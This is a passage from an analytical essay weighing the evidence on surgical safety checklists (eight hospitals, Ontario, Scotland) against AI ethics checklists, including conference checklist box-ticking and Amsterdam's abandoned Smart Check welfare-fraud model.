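| Ontario | 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after, at 101 hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Scotland | 6.8 million operations over 15 years | 0.76% | 0.46% |

The eight-hospital result has several possible explanations besides the checklist. Staff knew that researchers were studying them, and people often work more carefully when someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Before introducing the checklist, each hospital also learned where its care was deficient. At one hospital in a high-income country, staff carried out six key safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, for 94% of patients both before and after. Major complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, so the six steps can't explain the fall. Better teamwork might explain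 it, but the researchers could not measure how well teams held their briefings. Across the four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

Ontario's fall in deaths was not statistically significant either, but the checklist may still have helped. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the small fall was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations. The interval does rule out anything close to the halving that the eight hospitals saw.

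One explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the list. Hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010, but *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, disputes that figure in its title. Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Patients there had lower odds of death only if the team completed the whole list, but this may be partly because staff skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

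Another explanation is that earlier studies exaggerated the benefit. Hospitals that see an improvement after trying a checklist are more likely to publish than those that see none. Surgery was also getting safer for other reasons. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) includes a study of Auckland City Hospital, one of the original eight hospitals, where outcomes improved both before and after the checklist was introduced. The review found fewer deaths after the checklist in 12 of 13 studies, but that count gives the uncertain fall in Ontario the same weight as the much larger fall in the original eight hospitals.

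The Scottish study is better at separating a checklist's effect from a long-term trend. It used an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the years before a change and tests whether the level or slope shifts at the change. Qaiser and colleagues report that the death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 while hospitals were introducing it, and 0.019 afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient-safety programme, and the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme. Atul Gawande, who led the checklist's introduction and co-wrote the study, credited a "multi-year effort", according to the Scottish Government's *Fall in post-surgical deaths*.

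Staff can believe in a checklist and still use it badly. O’Connor, Reddin and colleagues surveyed 107 theatre staff at an Irish hospital for *Surgical checklists* (2013). Among surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses alike, the most common responses were strong agreement that the checklist improves patient safety and strong disagreement that everyone stops and listens while someone reads it out.

The surgical checklist probably saves lives where teams use it to talk to one another. Requiring hospitals to use it, and relying on their own reports that they did, seems to achieve much less.

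### Why ethics review is harder to test

Ethics checklists are harder to evaluate than surgical ones. Agreeing on who will gain power from a new system is much harder than agreeing on a count of surgical sponges. Surgical deaths usually appear within weeks, whereas a lender that predicts default within two years has to wait two years to check, and nobody may ever record what happened to the people it refused. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as success. A checklist might lead to fewer launches, smaller gaps between groups or faster appeals, and an organisation could improve one of these while another got worse.

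Small numbers of systems also make a checklist's effect hard to detect. If 10% of systems caused serious harm without a checklist and 5% did with a checklist, researchers would need about 430 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The median hospital in Ontario performed 654 operations in three months, but few organisations will ever review that many high-impact systems.

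These difficulties help explain why the research relies so heavily on asking people about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia.

### Effects on awareness

The clearest benefit of working through an ethics checklist is that people notice more. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), 38 university students took roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing impact assessments for an imagined generative AI system. Questionnaires before and after suggested that the exercise could change how they saw the system's risks and how much responsibility they thought AI experts had for dealing with harm. But the students had chosen a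 course on the ethics of AI and had no product to launch, so a company's engineers might respond differently.

For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt Microsoft's fairness checklist to their own projects. Three had already used it at work. Participants thought that adapting the list together helped a team agree on what fairness meant for its system, and one considered the resulting awareness more valuable than the completed template. Adapting the list also took effort that employers rarely recognised as work. One participant expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" when they reached the item about who gains and loses power.

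Deng and colleagues find that, across the industry, awareness has grown and more organisations use toolkits and guidelines, but training and support remain inadequate. Checklists may have helped raise awareness, but so may news coverage and the prospect of regulation.

Some practitioners fear that a checklist also narrows moral judgement. Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed the Microsoft list with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. In their paper, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), one practitioner warned that highly procedural processes lead to "really procedural understandings of fairness". For example, a team whose list covers race and sex may never think about applicants whose CVs the software can't read.

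Having no checklist is often worse, though. The same practitioners described teams that looked for fairness problems only "by happenstance", when an engineer spotted one or colleagues ran into each other in a hallway. A checklist at least ensures that somebody asks the same basic questions every time. Adding an open question about which harms the list has missed, and putting it to someone outside the team, would help keep the review from narrowing to the listed harms.

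### Effects on paperwork

Checklists reliably produce completed forms, but it is harder to tell how much thought went into them. Researchers publishing at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, complete the Responsible NLP Checklist, which has 23 questions on topics such as data, consent and potential risks. The conference published the answers for the papers it accepted in 2025, an unusually large collection. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 responses from 3,214 papers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*

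In the main part of the conference, 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. When authors answered no to a question and owed an explanation, about 45% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing at all. In 281 of 1,809 papers, or 15.5%, the answers contradicted each other. For example, an author might say that the project neither used nor created any datasets, software or models, and then say that the paper documented them. (The study's abstract gives a figure of 6%, but the counts support the higher one.)

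Some of these answers are better than they look. "We collected no personal data" could be a complete explanation in five words, and an author who admits to not discussing risks has answered honestly. The study also has no comparison group of authors without a checklist, so it can't show whether the questions led more people to think about risk. It does show that asking was not enough to make most authors discuss it.

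Authors may also have a reason to answer yes. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted. Careful authors probably write better papers and also give more yes answers, so reviewers may not have been rewarding the answers themselves. But some authors in that analysis gave the same answer to every question, which suggests that they were not reading the questions.

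Requiring longer answers doesn't solve the problem. In 2020 NeurIPS, a major AI conference, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, but it relaxed the requirement a year later. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, cite an analysis that found the quality of these statements patchy. Deng and colleagues also interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies about why they did or didn't consider the societal impact of their work. The reasons included pressure to move quickly, misconceptions about what counts as societal impact, and a lack of support.

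All this supports the familiar objection that checklists turn ethics into box-ticking. A defender could reply that a conference form is easy to fill in carelessly, because authors mostly report on themselves and reviewers rarely have time to follow every reference. A form that demands a test result, a threshold and a named owner is harder to complete without doing the work. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, but a language model could meet that in seconds. They also want the form to disable questions that can't apply, which would prevent contradictions but also remove a useful sign that an author was careless.

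Several practitioners in the 2020 design study feared that fixed thresholds would encourage gaming, so Madaio and colleagues left them out of the Microsoft list. Leaving them out makes sense for a list that many teams will use, but an individual review still needs a threshold, set before the test to make gaming harder.

Small organisations can struggle with the paperwork. Practitioners at start-ups in that study had no formal process for any part of software development. At ten minutes each, the 488 questions in the HR-RAI hiring toolkit would take a five-person company 81 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time. But a tiny company can sell software that screens applicants for hundreds of employers, and its size doesn't make its mistakes less harmful. Scrutiny should depend on what the system could do to people. A small company can save effort by dropping questions that don't apply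 and reusing test reports, but it should still test a high-impact system before selling it.

### Effects on decisions

There is very little evidence that checklists change which systems organisations launch. The practitioners who helped design the Microsoft checklist hoped that it would. Fairness work at their companies depended on a few committed people, who worried that objecting would damage their careers. One practitioner wanted a "big red button" that anyone could press without being labelled a troublemaker.

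The closest evidence in that study is one participant's account of accessibility checks, which test whether disabled people can use a product. At first, teams launched products even when a check found problems, but later such problems blocked launches. But accessibility has more settled technical standards than fairness, and the 2020 study did not test whether its own checklist had a similar effect. Four years later, participants in the adaptation study were still unsure who should decide whether a team had completed a checklist item properly, or what should happen next.

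Legal force may not be enough either, as the small number of bias audits posted under New York City's hiring law suggests.

An organisation can also use a checklist to make a launch it has already decided on look ethical. Critics call this ethics washing, a public commitment to ethics without the action to support it. Outsiders can look for it by comparing dates. If a company announced its product in March and began the ethics review in April, the review probably had little influence on the decision to launch. Outsiders can also ask how many proposals the organisation has refused, delayed or changed because of a review. Teams may drop their weakest proposals when they learn that someone will examine them, so having no refusals doesn't prove ethics washing, and the organisation should also count withdrawn proposals.

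A detailed record that names the known risk and the person who accepted it also makes it harder for the organisation to claim later that nobody knew.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a welfare-fraud model with most of the safeguards that checklists recommend, then abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The model, called Smart Check, flagged welfare applications for an investigator to examine more closely. Its 15 inputs excluded nationality, gender and age, and the city chose a type of model that people can inspect. The city also hired outside consultants, tested for bias, and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

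In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The team corrected this by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications.

| Stage | Whom the model wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| First version, tested on past cases | Non-Dutch applicants |
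| After reweighting, tested on past cases | Little difference between the groups |
| Pilot on new applications | Dutch applicants and women |

The correction mostly moved the bias rather than removing it. One plausible reason is that the model was trained on data about people whom officials had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants, who may have been quite different. The model was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city ended the project.

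The review can be seen as a failure. After years of careful work, the model was still unfair, and some applicants faced unnecessary investigations during the pilot. The city went ahead even though the people most likely to be affected had objected. Critics can reasonably conclude that it should have considered more seriously whether to build the model at all, rather than concentrating on how to build it.

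The review can also be read as a success, because it stopped a flawed system before the city adopted it permanently. Without the pilot, officials could have pointed to the corrected results on past cases and declared the model fair. They also published enough about the project for outsiders to examine it, which governments seldom do with fraud models.

The second reading is more persuasive about the pilot, but the first is more persuasive about everything before it. Results from real applications and officials' willingness to accept them stopped the model, rather than the documents and consultations. But a review that gave the council's objection more weight might have reached the same decision earlier, without exposing applicants to the model's mistakes. Ending the project also did not change how fair the caseworkers' own decisions were.

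### What gets a checklist used

No study has compared ethics checklists with and without particular features, so advice on how to design them has to draw on evidence from surgery, interviews and cases such as Amsterdam's.

The WHO list has only 19 items, but it is weak evidence for keeping checklists short. Staff ignore many lists of similar length, and most Ontario hospitals used a similar list without a clear fall in deaths. Urbach and colleagues note that a much broader system, with several checklists covering a patient's whole stay, achieved results like those of the original eight hospitals. Brevity mainly helps to keep people reading. According to research cited in the 2020 design study, airline pilots skipped or combined items they considered redundant and so missed critical actions. A reviewer could put the questions that might stop a project on one page and the rest in an appendix.

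The evidence is better for fitting the checklist into existing work. At the Irish hospital, staff often went through the checks when the anaesthetists were busiest, and the anaesthetists were the least engaged group. Practitioners in both of Madaio's checklist studies wanted the items attached to their existing meetings and tools. A lender could put its questions about proxies on the agenda of the meeting where the team chooses inputs, because it will be hard to remove an input by launch.

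Organisations also have to keep staff using a checklist after introducing it. O'Connor and colleagues cite a French hospital where use of the surgical checklist fell from 88% to 76% in its first year. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* (Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2016) describes a Chilean hospital that recruited respected surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses to lead the change and rehearsed with staff. Deaths among matched patients fell from 0.82% to 0.65%, although the researchers did not check how thoroughly staff completed the list. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues explain in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists* that South Carolina offered its hospitals a twelve-part programme because introducing checklists across whole populations had produced "uneven results".

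The authority to stop a project matters most when a team has already invested heavily in it. In Amsterdam, officials had that authority and used it after a bad pilot result. Many of the practitioners in the design study could raise a concern but could not delay a launch. A checklist should name the person who can stop the project, and that person's bonus should not depend on launching it.

Finally, false answers need consequences, so somebody has to look for them. Checking a sample is often enough. If a team gives 50 answers and five are false, a reviewer who picks ten at random and asks for the evidence has a 69% chance of finding at least one. If finding one leads to a full check and a delayed launch, the team has a good reason to answer accurately the first time. The penalty should apply only to false answers. A team that reports a failed test should get time to fix the problem, or other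 teams will learn to hide their own failures.
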